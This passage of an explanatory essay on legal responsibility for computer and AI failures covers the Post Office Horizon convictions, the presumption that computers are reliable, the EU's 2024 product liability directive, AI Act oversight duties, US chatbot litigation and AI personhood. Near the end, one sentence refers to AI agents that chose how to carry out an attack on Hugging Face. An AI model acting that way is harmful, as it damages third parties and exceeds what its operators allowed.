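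It is harder to say how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and warns that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. That is a fair point, but a prosecutor who must prove that a system works has to look for its faults, and will find it harder to keep quiet about any that turn up.

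### How the convictions came undone

Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters sued the Post Office as a group. In March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's argument that its contracts required sub-postmasters to make good shortfalls unless they could show they were not at fault. In December he found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

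A civil judgment does not overturn criminal convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but separate appeals were slow, and some people were too old, ill or distrustful to bring one. Parliament then took the very unusual step of quashing convictions in bulk, without requiring appeals, through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. Lloyd reports that the compensation schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people by the end of September 2026.

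Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found was also likely to have been faulty. The first Capture conviction has gone to the Court of Appeal, and Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. He complained that it was still arguing that the computer could not be wrong, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes debates. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon.

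### Reform of the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing the presumption. A year later a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to its "logical conclusion", as GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports.

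Members of the House of Lords tried to speed this up through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Her milder version in March would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable.

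She withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), he is willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but calls it an "absurdity" that the presumption itself would remain. He also asked for matching changes to the civil rules, since companies can use computer records to sue people as well as to prosecute them. The presumption therefore still appears to stand in December 2026, with reform left to rules of court.

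The main argument against abolishing the legal presumption that computers work correctly is that nearly all criminal cases now involve some computer evidence, and prosecutors can't call an engineer to testify about every text message. Baroness Kidron drew the opposite conclusion in an earlier debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. She asked how computer evidence can stay above the law if it is going to be everywhere.

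Both sides could accept a rule that separates kinds of evidence. The ministry has suggested covering what software generates, including AI output, but not what a device merely records, such as a text message. Probable Futures, a group of academics who answered the ministry's questions, proposed three tiers of scrutiny and placing the burden of proof on the prosecution. Other countries already require more than England does. According to Lord Arbuthnot's summary of a letter from the minister, digital evidence in French courts must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols before a court relies on its output.

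In the United States, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has proposed a Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. According to National Law Review, the party using AI output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. The committee reviewed the draft again on 7 May 2026, after public comment (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

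### Software as a product in the European Union

Moffatt had to prove carelessness, whereas under product liability law an injured person has to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's first directive on the subject dates from 1985, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) mention AI systems. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

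A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Suppose a heating controller learns from a household's habits and, two years after purchase, runs the water hot enough to scald a child. Its maker could have argued that the controller was safe when sold. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. According to the recitals, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

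The rules on evidence could have been written with Horizon in mind. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if any one of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
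- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use

If the product is defective and the damage is the kind such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation as well. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the product is technically complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. An English defendant facing Horizon's records starts from the opposite position, because she has to find a reason to doubt a system that only her accuser can inspect.

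The directive would not have helped Moffatt or most sub-postmasters, even if it had applied where they lived. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Someone who has lost only money, whether on an air fare or a false shortfall, needs another kind of claim.

Bad advice is a harder case. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the principle that information is not a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would argue that the answer was information, and the injured person would argue that it was the behaviour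 of defective software. Courts will have to choose, and the injured person's argument seems better, because the model produced the sentence and no author had written it beforehand.

Makers are also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer of an opaque AI model could try to use it for a failure that no known test would have revealed.

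Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's Product Liability Act in December 2025. Delay elsewhere disadvantages injured people, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so a claimant in a country that is late cannot invoke the new presumptions directly against a company. Judges there have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state.

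A second proposal would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims for harm from AI, including harms such as discrimination that the product rules don't cover. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The duty to put someone in charge

Product liability law compensates people after an accident, while the EU's AI Act tries to prevent some accidents by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

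Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The wording requires more than keeping a human in the loop. A clerk who can overrule a program, but has twenty seconds per case and no way to see why it flagged someone, cannot oversee it effectively. The experiments with radiologists cast doubt on whether people supervise machines well even under good conditions. The duty may still help an injured person in court. If a system harms someone because its maker gave the overseer no workable way to stop it, the maker may have broken a mandatory safety rule, and a court applying the new directive could then presume that the system was defective.

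### American courts and legislatures

The leading American ruling on AI as a product concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, and in May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations. This is much the same distinction as in the horseradish case, and it is just as hard to draw when a chatbot's design determines what its characters write. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and no higher court has reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill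 in September 2025 that would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, own property, and sue or be sued. Companies have it, so it does not require a mind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could pay for the damage they caused. Critics replied that this would mostly protect manufacturers. A company has assets that a court can seize, but a robot would have only the money somebody chose to give it.

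American lawmakers have mostly moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and forbid AI systems to own property or serve as company officers. In March 2025 a federal appeal court ruled more narrowly, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a machine cannot be the author of a work under the Copyright Act. The Act's provisions are written for an author who can own property, has a lifespan and may leave heirs.

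A California law in force since January 2026 directly addresses the argument that Air Canada tried. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from claiming in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

### Which person answers?

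Calling an AI system a tool has a clear legal advantage, because a company then cannot avoid responsibility for harm by blaming the system. A program cannot pay compensation, and fining it would deter nobody. The same reasoning makes OpenAI responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, even though its agents chose how to carry it out.

But calling a system a tool doesn't settle which person should answer for its errors. Everyday experience suggests the user, since we seldom blame a hammer's maker when someone hits a thumb with it. The chatbot and Horizon were both tools, yet the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, while the Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for what Horizon calculated, although they had neither chosen the system nor been able to inspect or repair it. The Post Office could do this without anyone thinking of Horizon as more than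 a tool. If anything, Horizon's reputation as a plain, dependable tool made the accusations easier to believe.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the wider pattern, in which the human operator nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator shields the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, where the public focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

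A legal duty of oversight could make this worse if an organisation appoints an overseer mainly to have someone to blame. Article 14 partly guards against that by putting the first obligation on the provider. A court or an employer could also ask whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the error. A lawyer who files invented cases has all three, but a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington had none of them.

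Holding the maker liable for damage can also cost less overall. Suppose the maker could find and fix a fault for £100,000, while each of 10,000 users would have to spend £500 on extra checks to guard against it. The users' checks would cost £5 million in total, and some would still fail. A maker that has to pay for the damage has a reason to make the cheaper repair. But the user should be responsible when the danger comes from an unusual use that only the user knows about.

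In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described how sometimes nobody passes the test. The maker of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to control it, so blaming either of them seems unfair. Strict product liability lets an injured person collect compensation from the maker without showing that anyone deserves blame, but it leaves open who, if anyone, does.

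The other half remains in criminal law, where punishing someone for an error they could neither foresee nor prevent would repeat the injustice the sub-postmasters suffered. If a careful developer releases a well-tested system and it kills someone in a way nobody anticipated, it may be right that the company pays compensation and nobody goes to prison. That is acceptable only if the developer really was careful, which an outsider can check only with access to the test records.
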